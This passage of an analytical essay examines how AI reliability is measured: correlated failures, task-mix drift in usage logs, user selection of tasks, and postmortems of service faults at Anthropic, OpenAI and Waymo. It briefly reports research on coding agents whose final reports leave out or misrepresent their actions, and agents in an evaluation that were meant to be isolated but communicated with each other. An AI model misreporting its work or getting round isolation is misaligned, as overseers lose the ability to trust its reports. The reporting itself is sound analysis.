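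But in the same results, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than this formula predicts. Mistral 24B, for example, succeeded on 63% of them, compared with a predicted 30%. Six models did worse than predicted on medium tasks. The exponents are rough guesses about relative length, and each category contains different tasks, so we can't infer much from either result about correlation between steps.

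Khanal and colleagues also point to runs that ended before completing even the first subtask. These made up 1% of GLM-4.5 Air's runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues interpret this increase as evidence that errors are correlated across steps, but it could equally mean that long tasks begin with harder subtasks, or that a longer assignment makes the same first subtask harder.

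### Copies of one agent that talk to each other

Agents that exchange messages share a history too. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) created groups of eight agents from one Qwen3 model. Each agent received one of two private briefings about how to divide a budget. In some groups the agents then talked in pairs for 30 rounds, and in others they didn't interact. All agents answered a ten-question personality questionnaire, unrelated to the budget, before and after.

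The answers of the agents that talked changed more. The difference was 0.92 points in one budget scenario and 0.91 in the other, summed over five personality traits, or about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a group of interacting agents counts as one observation, however many agents it contains. Their estimates of how similar the changes were within groups are less clear:

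| Scenario | Did the agents interact? | Intraclass correlation | Agents | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community grant | Yes | −0.079 | 64 | 64 |
| Community grant | No | 0.129 | 40 | 21 |
| Workplace budget | Yes | 0.034 | 64 | 52 |
| Workplace budget | No | 0.043 | 40 | 31 |

In both scenarios, the correlation was higher among agents that had not interacted, so conversation can't explain the largest loss of information, from 40 agents to the equivalent of 21. With five or eight groups per condition, estimates would typically fall 0.07 to 0.09 above or below zero even if the true correlation were zero, so none of the four estimates is clearly different from zero.

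The experiment therefore shows that a long interaction changes agents, but not that it makes their outcomes more correlated. Agents that spent the 30 rounds reasoning alone showed about three quarters of the extra change, so most of it doesn't come from the other agents. The remaining difference between talking and working alone was not statistically significant. Treating each group as one observation is still safer, because agents that read each other's messages can influence each other. But the study did not measure task success, so its figures can't serve as design effects for it.

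### From steps to separate requests

*ToolTurns* (2026) is closer to a real session because it scores an opening request and two follow-ups separately. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 74.7% of opening requests, about 65% of first follow-ups and 68.6% of second ones. GPT-5.4-mini lost only 2.1 points between the opening request and the second follow-up, but it started from 57.6%. For every model, most of the drop in accuracy came at the first follow-up. If each mistake steadily made the next more likely, accuracy would probably have kept falling at the second.

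The follow-ups depend on the earlier conversation, however, so they may be harder than the opening request. The grader also didn't see the tool results from earlier requests, which could make correctly reused information look unsupported. Success rates for each position in the dialogue also don't measure dependence between outcomes. Measuring it would require comparing success rates on the same second request after the first request succeeded and after it failed.

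One of Zhao's comparisons is more informative about unrelated tasks because Qwen3-8B received a batch of calculations that didn't use each other's results. Doubling the batch from 24 to 48 lowered the chance of getting the first 24 all right by 3.6 percentage points from 99.9%. A user who pastes many unrelated questions into one message may therefore lose some accuracy. Later questions sent in separate messages can't affect earlier answers this way, because the model hasn't seen them yet.

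The planted errors carry over most directly when a later task uses a value from an earlier one. The assistant that mistook euros for dollars may still translate an unrelated letter correctly. Self-conditioning could also affect similar tasks that don't share a value, such as labelling a series of customer complaints. The experiments with planted errors support this only for long runs of nearly identical requests, and mainly for models that answer without reasoning.

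A memory that lasts across sessions could carry a mistake into a new chat, but most experiments on memory so far look at a single task. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep a short running summary instead of relying on the full conversation, which significantly improved their accuracy on instructions that arrived in pieces. Khanal and colleagues gave untrained agents a scratchpad for notes, which lowered the scores of six of ten models on longer tasks and helped none. Every run started with a fresh workspace, so a wrong note could not reach the next task. A direct test would plant a false note in an assistant's lasting memory and compare its later tasks with the same tasks after a correct note.

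## How users and their tasks change in deployed systems

Users of a deployed system choose their own tasks, whereas researchers chose the tasks in the experiments above. Users' choices change with the date, with who has signed up and with what the system can do. These changes are a form of drift, so they can alter the success rate itself.

### Changes in the mix and changes in success

If an operator sorts tasks into types, the success rate at time t is the sum over types of each type's share of use times its success rate:

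p(t) = Σ wₖ(t) · sₖ(t)

Here wₖ(t) is the share of tasks at time t that belong to type k, and sₖ(t) is the system's success rate on them.

Suppose a system succeeds on 98% of easy tasks and 80% of hard ones. If 70% of tasks are easy and 30% are hard, its success rate is 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 80% = 92.6%. If the mix shifts to half and half, the rate falls to 89%, though the system hasn't changed. Failures rise from 7.4% to 11% of tasks, so the people who fix them have about 50% more work. A test of 10,000 independent tasks from the old mix would have had a standard error of only 0.26 points, and its confidence interval would have been well above the new rate.

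With two types of task, a new mix changes the overall success rate by the change in share times the gap between the two types' success rates, which here is 0.2 × 18 = 3.6 points. Even a large shift in the mix barely changes the overall rate if the system does about equally well on both types.

Shares and success rates can also change together. The change in the average between two dates then splits exactly into two sums:

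change in p = Σ (change in wₖ) · (average sₖ) + Σ (average wₖ) · (change in sₖ)

The averages are over the two dates. Suppose the developer raises success on hard tasks from 80% to 87.2% while the mix shifts to half and half. The overall rate is again 92.6%, as if nothing had changed, but the formula shows a loss of 2.9 points from the mix and a gain of 2.9 from the better system.

### How usage studies sampled and judged success

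AI companies study samples of their own logs. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified messages to OpenAI's chatbot (*How People Use ChatGPT*, 2025). Anthropic measured how often its Claude models succeeded in November 2025 (*Economic primitives*, 2026) and again in February 2026 (*Learning curves*, 2026). It also studied Claude Code, its coding agent (*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, 2026). Iscenko, Strand and colleagues mapped the use of Google's Gemini (*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, 2026), using a sample that PPC Land dates to two weeks in April 2026.

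| Study | Period | Sample | How it judged success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | May 2024 to June 2025 | About 1.1 million conversations, one message from each | A model looked for satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message |
| Anthropic, *Economic primitives* | One week in November 2025 | 1 million chat conversations and 1 million API records | Claude assessed the transcript |
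| Anthropic, *Learning curves* | One week in February 2026 | Chat conversations and API records | Claude assessed the transcript |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | October 2025 to April 2026 | About 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people | A model assessed the transcript and looked for evidence such as passing tests |
| Iscenko and colleagues | April 2026 | About 15 million interactions | Not measured |

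(The API is the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model.)

None of these studies observed what happened after the conversation. The ChatGPT measure also doesn't cover users who leave without replying, whether they are satisfied or have given up. Anthropic checked its chat classifiers against a human researcher's ratings of a small set of transcripts, and its API classifiers on a mix of internal and synthetic data. It considers the classifiers directionally accurate but not exact.

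A model that grades long transcripts can be much too lenient. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check coding agents' claims about their own work, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims they found unsupported. If a grader is more lenient on some types of task than on others, a change in the mix of tasks changes the measured success rate even when the true success rate is the same for every type.

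Success rates also depend on how a study defines success. Anthropic counted 77% of Claude Code sessions with apparent novices as at least partly successful, but only 15% as successful with hard evidence. Success rates therefore can't be compared directly across these studies, though changes within one study are more informative.

### How the mix has shifted

According to Chatterji and colleagues, the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025, while total messages grew almost sixfold. Most of the shift came from existing users changing how they used the product rather than from new users with different habits, so the mix of messages would have changed even within a fixed group of users. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes newer OpenAI data in which the work share fell steadily until December 2025.

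The mix of topics also changed over about the same year. Writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages, and technical help fell from 12% to around 5%. Requests for information rose from 14% to 24%, and multimedia, such as creating images, rose from 2% to just over 7%.

These figures allow a rough check on how much the change in the mix of topics affected users' satisfaction. Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025, which means they rose from about 75% to over 80% of rated interactions. Multimedia and technical help had the lowest ratios of good to bad, at 1.7 and 2.7, and self-expression had the highest, at just over seven. The mix would have had its largest possible effect if writing did as badly as technical help and every growing topic except multimedia did as well as self-expression. Even then, it would account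 for only about 1.5 of the five percentage points, assuming that users rated a similar share of messages in each topic. Most of the gain must have come from within these broad topics, through better models, more skilful users or easier requests.

Anthropic found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude's chat product between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. The combined share of the ten most common tasks also fell, from 24% to 19%. Some of the drop in coursework came from winter holidays, so an analyst who compares only two weeks could mistake a seasonal change for a lasting one.

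For the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations continuously instead of in single weeks and found regular cycles. Personal use makes up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On the day before the US tax deadline in April, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

A weekly cycle like this could move the success rate by a few points. In *Economic primitives*, Anthropic put the success rate at 78% for help with everyday personal life and 61% for software development. If the extra personal use at weekends were all help with everyday life and replaced only software development, the average success rate would be about 2.5 points higher at weekends than on weekdays. A company that tested only on weekdays would miss this difference, however many tasks it tested.

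The mix of tasks in a product can shift partly because users take some tasks to other products. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical help declined in ChatGPT because programming moved to the API and to coding agents. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) tracks ChatGPT use up to September 2026. It leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it probably under-represents technical work.

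Moving a task from one product to another can also change how many times a log counts it. A coding job that would have been one chat conversation can become many API records in Claude Code, which splits the work into smaller calls. Each API record is a single request and response, sometimes from the middle of a session. In November 2025, Anthropic found a success rate of 67% for chat conversations and 49% for API records. Chat users can correct a poor first answer before anyone scores the conversation. If people moved their coding from chat to Claude Code, the average success rate across both could therefore fall even if every job turned out as well as before.

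The mix of users has changed fastest for agents. OpenAI reports that weekly enterprise Codex users have increased 108-fold in legal work, 41-fold in sales and fivefold in engineering since February 2026. The ratio of legal users to engineering users has therefore grown about 22-fold. A reliability figure from February would mostly reflect engineers' tasks.

### New, experienced and heavy users

Success rates also differ between users. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The experienced users' conversations succeeded about five percentage points more often, though the report's summary describes the gap as 10%. Comparing conversations only within the same narrow task reduced the gap to about three points, and adding controls for model, country and type of use brought it to about four.

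This is consistent with people learning to use the system better, but doesn't prove that they do. Early adopters may always have been more skilful. People who got poor results may also have left, and the data contain no conversations from anyone who had stopped using Claude. An analyst would have to follow the same people over time, including those who leave, to separate learning from these other explanations.

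For forecasting, the cause matters less than the size of the gap. If experienced users' share of conversations fell from 50% to 30% after a rush of sign-ups, a five-point gap would lower the average success rate by one point. The gap creates little correlation between one user's tasks. If each group had half of all conversations and the average success rate were 67%, ρ would be only about 0.003. At 20 tasks per user, the design effect would be 1.05, compared with 2.9 for the ρ of 0.1 in the earlier example. Users differ in many other ways, so the true ρ is probably higher, but none of these studies reports it.

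Expertise in the task seems to matter more than time since signing up. For Claude Code, Anthropic found hard evidence of success in 15% of novices' sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject. But a model judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. It rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly may have made its user look less expert, which would exaggerate the gap.

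An average over tasks gives more weight to the experience of heavy users. In ChatGPT, people who signed up earlier have consistently sent more messages than those who joined later. Chatterji and colleagues therefore drew two samples from a subset of about 130,000 users. One represented users in proportion to how much they wrote, and the other included at most six messages from each user.

Whether an average counts users equally or weights them by volume can matter more when some people use a system much more than others. OpenAI reports that Codex produces more than 85% of the text its average employee gets from the company's AI tools, but 99.8% of the company's total, because Codex users generate far more text than their colleagues. If work outside Codex failed constantly, an average weighted by volume would barely change, even though that work is a noticeable part of what the average employee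 sees. For Claude chats, by contrast, Anthropic says that sampling by conversation or by user gave similar results in its past work.

Sampling can also make a log look less clustered than it is. The Claude Code study has only about 1.7 sessions per person, so correlation within users can hardly affect its error bars, just as repeated prompts have little effect on Chatbot Arena's. A company that analyses its complete log has many more sessions from each person and can't ignore this correlation. Sparse sampling also doesn't remove correlation from events that affect all users in the same week, such as a holiday or a new model.

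### Sessions from the same repository

Coding sessions can also cluster by repository, the shared store that holds a project's code. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured this in 5,851 sessions that developers had recorded in 205 repositories. Most of the sessions used Claude Code. They report intraclass correlations for three behaviours, each calculated from the sessions that had the necessary records.

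| Behaviour | What it measures | Sessions | ρ within a repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | How much of its stated plan the agent did not carry out in order | 2,646 | 0.155 |
| Omission | The share of its actions that the agent's final report leaves out | 5,115 | 0.082 |
| Repair | How much more the report resembles the plan than what the agent did | 2,327 | 0.153 |

If each set of sessions were spread evenly over all 205 repositories, the design effects would be between 2.6 and 3.0. The 5,115 sessions for omission, for example, would carry about as much information as 1,700 independent sessions. Uneven numbers of sessions per repository would make the design effects larger. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accordingly used standard errors clustered by repository.

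These correlations are between behaviours, and task success could be more or less correlated. An agent can abandon its plan because it found a better one, and it can complete a task but leave most of its actions out of the report. The figures show that real coding sessions within a project can be noticeably alike, but not why. Sessions in one repository share a codebase, and they may also share a developer, a coding agent and a model version.

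### How reliability changes what people ask for

People stop giving a system the tasks it fails on and give it harder ones when it improves. Which tasks appear in the log therefore depends on the reliability that the operator wants to measure.

Suppose an AI system succeeds on 95% of the easier half of the tasks a team could delegate and 40% of the harder half. If the team delegated everything, the success rate would be 67.5%. After some bad experiences, the team delegates only one in five of the harder tasks, and the logged success rate is 86%. Then a new model raises success on the harder half to 70%, and the team starts delegating all of those tasks again. The logged success rate falls to 82.5%, even though the system is now better on the harder tasks and no worse on the easier ones.

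Anthropic's *Economic primitives* warns that logs overstate what a model could do on the full range of work if users avoid tasks they expect the model to fail. It also warns that a better model may not raise the observed success rate, because people may respond by bringing harder versions of the same tasks. In the API data, success fell from about 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. In chat, success fell more slowly, and the line reached 50% only by extrapolation, at 19 hours. METR's benchmark, where users don't choose the tasks, put the 50% point at about two hours for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Users' choice of tasks may explain part of the difference, and so may their chance to correct Claude during a chat.

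Recent logs are consistent with people bringing harder work to better systems. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. The estimated value of the average session, based on what a freelancer would charge for the work, rose by 27%. For Codex, Wharton's *From Asking to Doing* reports that the share of users assigning a task that would take a person a full workday has grown nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. According to Vaughan's *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), that figure comes from a sample of between 0.1% and 4% of active users, and automated classifiers estimated how complex each task was.

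These trends could also come from new users with different jobs, or from people discovering new uses. A study of software developers by METR (2026) provides more direct evidence. An earlier METR study had found that AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower in early 2025. The follow-up, which began in August 2025, covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

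Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Other developers refused to join the study at all, though METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Some developers said they took on different types of task when they had agents. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

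In the raw results, developers from the earlier study took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the tasks and developers missing from the study are those for which AI helps most. The study measured time rather than success, so its results can't be used to correct reliability figures. But it confirms that people choose tasks according to what they expect from the tool.

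The direction of the bias depends on the setting. In METR's experiment, developers who submitted a task risked having to do it without AI, so they withheld tasks that suited AI. Users of an ordinary product withhold tasks they expect the AI to fail on, which makes the system look more reliable in the logs. Retries of failed tasks make it look less reliable, since one hard task can be logged as several failures.

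Users who give up also affect the recorded success rate. Anthropic found that among Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions ended with a failure and no code written, compared with 5% to 7% of other users' sessions. If discouraged novices then stop using the system, the success rate in later logs rises even though the system hasn't improved.

### Reweighting old results to a new mix

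When only the mix has changed, an operator can combine the old success rates with the new shares instead of repeating the whole test:

reweighted success rate = Σ wₖ(new) · sₖ(old)

For the easy and hard tasks, this gives 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 80% = 89%, the correct answer. If tasks are independent within each type and the new shares are known exactly, the standard error is

√( Σ wₖ(new)² · sₖ(1−sₖ)/nₖ )

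where nₖ is the number of old test tasks of type k. With 700 easy and 300 hard tasks in the old test, the standard error is about 1.2 points. A new test of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from the new mix would have a standard error of about 1.0. The reweighted estimate is slightly less precise because half of it now depends on only 300 hard tasks.

Anthropic does something similar to estimate how much of a job Claude could do. Its measure of "effective AI coverage" weights Claude's success rate on each task in an occupation by the share of a worker's time the task takes, instead of by how often the task appears in Claude's logs. Data-entry workers score highly even though only two of their nine tasks appear in the data, because Claude succeeds at the one that takes up most of their day. Microbiologists score lower than a simple count of tasks would suggest, because Claude can't do their laboratory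 work, which takes the most time.

Reweighting fails for task types that nobody has tested, because there is no sₖ(old) to put into the formula. Suppose 10% of new use is of an untested type and the other 90% has a reweighted success rate of 89%. The overall rate could be anywhere from 80.1%, if every untested task fails, to 90.1%, if they all succeed. More tests of the familiar types can't narrow this range. A reliability estimate has to account for tasks that never appear in the logs, because users will see the failures. Effective AI coverage can leave those tasks out, since it measures how much of a job Claude demonstrably does.

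Reweighting also fails if the success rate changes within a task type. The estimated value of Claude Code sessions rose by about a third for fixing code and by about 43% for building something new, so tasks with the same label probably became more demanding. In the example, if the new hard tasks succeed 70% of the time instead of 80%, the true average is 84% and the reweighted figure is five points too high. The standard error doesn't reflect this bias, because it measures only sampling error in the old test. Selection makes the problem worse when the old rates come from logs, because logs include only the hard tasks that users were willing to delegate at the time, and users may later delegate the ones they had been avoiding.

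Dividing tasks into finer types reduces this problem but leaves fewer old results for each type and more types with none. An operator can instead score a small fresh sample of each type and compare its success rate with the old one, using the tests for change over time described below. With 100 fresh hard tasks, a fall from 80% to 70% would be about two standard errors, so this check would catch large changes but often miss smaller ones.

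Reweighting works better as a sensitivity check when an operator can only guess at what is missing. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusts METR's results for the tasks and developers that the study probably lost, which raises the estimated speedup from 6% to about 20%. The higher figure indicates how far selection might have moved the estimate, but it is not an estimate of the true speedup because the analysis deliberately uses assumptions that favour a large one.

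## Incident reports of service faults that affect many tasks

A fault in the service can also lower the success rate, even when users and their tasks stay the same. Operators sometimes publish accounts of these faults, which engineers call postmortems. Postmortems are the most direct evidence of latent performance states, because by the time operators write one, they have usually found out what went wrong and when it began.

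### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explained that some users had been getting worse answers from Claude since early August because of three separate faults. Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip and offers them through its own products and API, and through two cloud platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

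On 5 August, a routing error began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for longer inputs, of up to a million tokens. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

A second fault began on 25 August, when a wrong setting on some of the API's servers made the models occasionally pick very unlikely tokens. A few people who asked in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault lasted until 28 August for two Opus models and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

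The third fault came from new code for choosing the next token, which exposed an older bug in a compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions). The servers sometimes excluded the most probable token. This depended on the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, and on unrelated details such as whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so anyone who saw only the outcomes could have mistaken the fault for a language model's ordinary randomness. Because a batch can contain requests from several people, one user's failures could depend on how many requests other users were sending.

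The faults also depended on where a customer bought access. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. A company that tested Sonnet 4 through Vertex AI would almost certainly have missed the fault, and its results would have been a poor guide to how the same model performed on Anthropic's own API.

### What sticky routing does

About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some had many misrouted messages because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had handled a request, follow-ups were likely to go to the same server.

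Suppose a user sends 44 requests, and each has an independent 0.8% chance of going to a wrong server. The chance of at least one misrouted request is

1 − 0.992^44 ≈ 30%

Most affected users would have only one misrouted request. If the 44 requests instead form four sessions of 11, and all requests in a session go to the same type of server, the chance of at least one misrouted request falls to 1 − 0.992^4, or about 3%. But every affected user then has at least 11 misrouted requests. The overall share of misrouted requests is 0.8% in both cases.

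The published figures can't show how closely Claude's users fitted either pattern. The 0.8% and 16% are shares of all Sonnet 4 requests, the first over the initial weeks and the second over a single hour. The 30% is a share of Claude Code users and has no stated period, though it presumably covers the whole episode. At 16%, two independently routed requests would give a 29% chance of at least one bad one. At 0.8%, 500 such requests would give a 98% chance, so 30% looks low if Claude Code users typically sent hundreds. But Anthropic didn't report how many requests they sent, or how many of those went to Sonnet 4.

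It also didn't report how often misrouted requests failed, so estimating the effect on reliability figures requires guessing that rate. Suppose 5% of tasks fail on the right servers, and each session contains 20 tasks that all run on the same type of server.

| Failure rate on the wrong servers | Average failure rate, 0.8% misrouted | Design effect, 0.8% misrouted | Average failure rate, 16% misrouted | Design effect, 16% misrouted |
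|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.04% | 1.01 | 5.8% | 1.12 |
| 20% | 5.12% | 1.07 | 7.4% | 1.84 |
| 50% | 5.36% | 1.60 | 12.2% | 5.83 |

In the early weeks, the fault would hardly have changed the average, and it would have noticeably changed the error bar only if misrouted tasks failed very often. But it could still have greatly affected the people whose tasks went to the wrong servers. Someone with 20 tasks has a 37% chance of five or more failures at a failure rate of 20%, compared with about a 0.26% chance at a rate of 5%.

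The design effects in the table cover only dependence within sessions. The jump in the share of misrouted requests at the end of August raised the risk for all sessions at once, so outcomes in separate sessions became related too. Shared state of this kind keeps the error bar from shrinking below a certain width, however many tasks a log contains.

Sticky routing also makes retries less useful. A user who asked Claude to try again after a bad answer was likely to reach the same server.

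### A fault that tests on fresh sessions can't reach

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another wave of complaints to three changes in the software around its models. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API.

| Change | Dates | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how much the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Users who kept the default |
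| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | Sessions with the new instruction |

Someone testing an up-to-date copy of Claude Code between 10 and 16 April would have encountered none of these problems, but two weeks earlier they could have encountered two at once. Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation because each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule.

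The idle-session fault started as an attempt to save users money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for each change remain available to the model on later turns. It also stores recent conversations in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. After a long pause, the conversation is no longer cached and the next request costs more. Anthropic therefore decided to delete old reasoning a single time when a user returned after more than an hour.

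Because of a bug, the software deleted Claude's earlier reasoning again on every later turn until the session ended. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step was deleted. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had taken its earlier steps, and users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

An automated test usually opens a new session, runs one task without a long break and closes the session. Such a test never pauses for an hour, so it cannot trigger this fault. Suppose 10% of real tasks follow a long pause in their session, and 15% of those fail, compared with 5% of all other tasks. The true failure rate is 6%, but tests in new sessions would show about 5%, however many were run. The misrouting fault, however, could affect any Sonnet 4 request of ordinary length on the API, so a large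 enough sample of real traffic would have included some misrouted requests.

Bounds on rare failures are even less reliable. After 3,000 fresh sessions without a serious failure, the rule-of-three bound of one in 1,000 applies only to tasks that don't follow a long pause. If a serious failure occurred whenever a user returned after an hour, the overall rate would be 10%, yet all 3,000 tests would still pass. Testing a hundred sessions with a pause in the middle would reveal more about this fault than testing any number without one.

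Resetting the software to its initial state after each demand, as Ladkin and Littlewood require, makes test outcomes less dependent. But it also removes every condition that builds up during a session, so the independent results describe the software in a state that few long-term users encounter.

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation by OpenAI's Codex team after users complained that the coding agent was getting worse. When a session nearly fills the model's context, Codex writes a summary, clears the conversation and continues from the summary. The team's evaluations confirmed that performance fell as the number of summaries in a session grew. The team also found that a growing share of sessions used them. A benchmark whose tasks all fit in the context can't measure this decline because its tasks never trigger a summary.

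### Why evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic says that its evaluations in 2025 didn't capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A benchmark that scores only the final result counts a recovered mistake as a success, even though the user lost time. Anthropic also ran evaluations regularly but not continuously on its production systems, and it planned to start doing so to catch errors like the misrouting.

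Even tests on real traffic would have had trouble detecting the fault at first. If misrouted tasks failed 20% of the time instead of 5%, misrouting 0.8% of tasks would raise the average failure rate by 0.12 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, Anthropic would have needed more than 500,000 independent tasks from before the fault began and as many from after. A test comparing the affected servers with normal ones would have needed only about 75 tasks from each, but nobody knew yet that the type of server mattered.

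Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made the faults harder to diagnose. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect the increase with a load-balancing change that seemed ordinary.

In 2026 the idle-session bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed its reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. It has since decided that more of its staff should use the exact public version, because staff who use a different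 version are sampling from a different system.

The instruction to write shorter messages lowered no scores in several weeks of internal testing. Engineers then ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. A drop of that size is also easy to miss because, at 80% success on 500 tasks, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points, though using the same tasks for both scores makes it smaller.

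The lower reasoning default doesn't fit the pattern, because Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results before the change. Better statistics wouldn't have prevented this mistake, since the company knowingly accepted the loss in exchange for faster answers. It reversed the decision when users objected.

Users noticed both episodes before Anthropic could explain them. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, observes that the many complaints in the second episode were grounded in real problems. But complaints alone don't prove that a service has entered a bad state. The Codex team investigated complaints full-time for a week and found no single large cause. They found that some older hardware performed slightly worse, which they removed, and that a bug made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Part of the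 change came from users' setups, which had become more complex.

One of the team's first steps was to link each piece of user feedback to the hardware that had handled the session. Once a log records the hardware, an analyst can compare failure rates between types of machine, and poor hardware is no longer a latent state.

### A power cut and a fleet of driverless cars

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage caused a surge in these requests, and some vehicles waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

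Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service. Some signals were dark from noon, but the vehicles had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual number and responses slowed. The company suspended rides at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's criteria of lasting at least two minutes and requiring outside assistance. More than 96% of these stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself.

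A simple queue shows how trouble can start so suddenly. Suppose the remote workers can answer 40 requests a minute. At 35 requests a minute, they keep up and waits are short. At 45, the backlog grows by five a minute. After 16 minutes 80 vehicles are waiting, and a new request takes two minutes to reach the front, so every vehicle that sends one now makes a reportable stop. The vehicles' ability to recognise a dark signal hasn't changed. Testing them one at a time, even at thousands of dark signals, would never fill the queue. (These numbers are invented. According to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account by the county transportation authority of a public hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote workers to vehicles.)

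Some robotaxis were also blocking others, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, which noted that such a jam may be difficult to clear for a system that treats each vehicle as independent. The failures in a cluster like this share a cause, and one failure also causes the next.

The stops happened together, so they probably did more harm than the same number spread over a year. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. SFCTA also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused the number of stops with the number of vehicles.

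Waymo had driven more than 100 million fully autonomous miles, and its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. For this kind of failure, a large outage is closer to an independent unit than a mile is, and 100 million miles may include very few large outages.

Evaluators can also wrongly assume that software agents run separately. METR (2026) found in August that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated with each other, so their runs can't count as independent observations.

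### What incident reports leave out

These cases show that a shared condition can change the outcomes of many tasks at once, in products with very many users. They are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens, because they become public only when someone notices the fault and the operator can explain it and chooses to publish. Waymo, for example, at first treated its number of stops as confidential, and Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes how little the company told regulators on 9 January. Three weeks later Waymo released the number voluntarily, but still claimed that such data are confidential.

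Larger collections have the same weakness. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 high-severity incidents in a service that runs language models into four groups: failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the models, and operations. All four can affect many requests at once. But because the sample contains only severe incidents, it can't show how common mild ones are, and a fault that worsened 0.8% of answers might not have qualified as severe. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns of a similar problem with voluntary reports from aviation staff. Many events go unreported, so the reports are useful for identifying hazards but generally not for determining distributions or trends.

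Status pages record more incidents in less detail. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), an October notice, lists three affected parts of the API but gives no failure rate. The page reports availability only as a total across all models, customer tiers and types of error. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a November notice, lists the times and products affected by elevated errors but also gives no rates.

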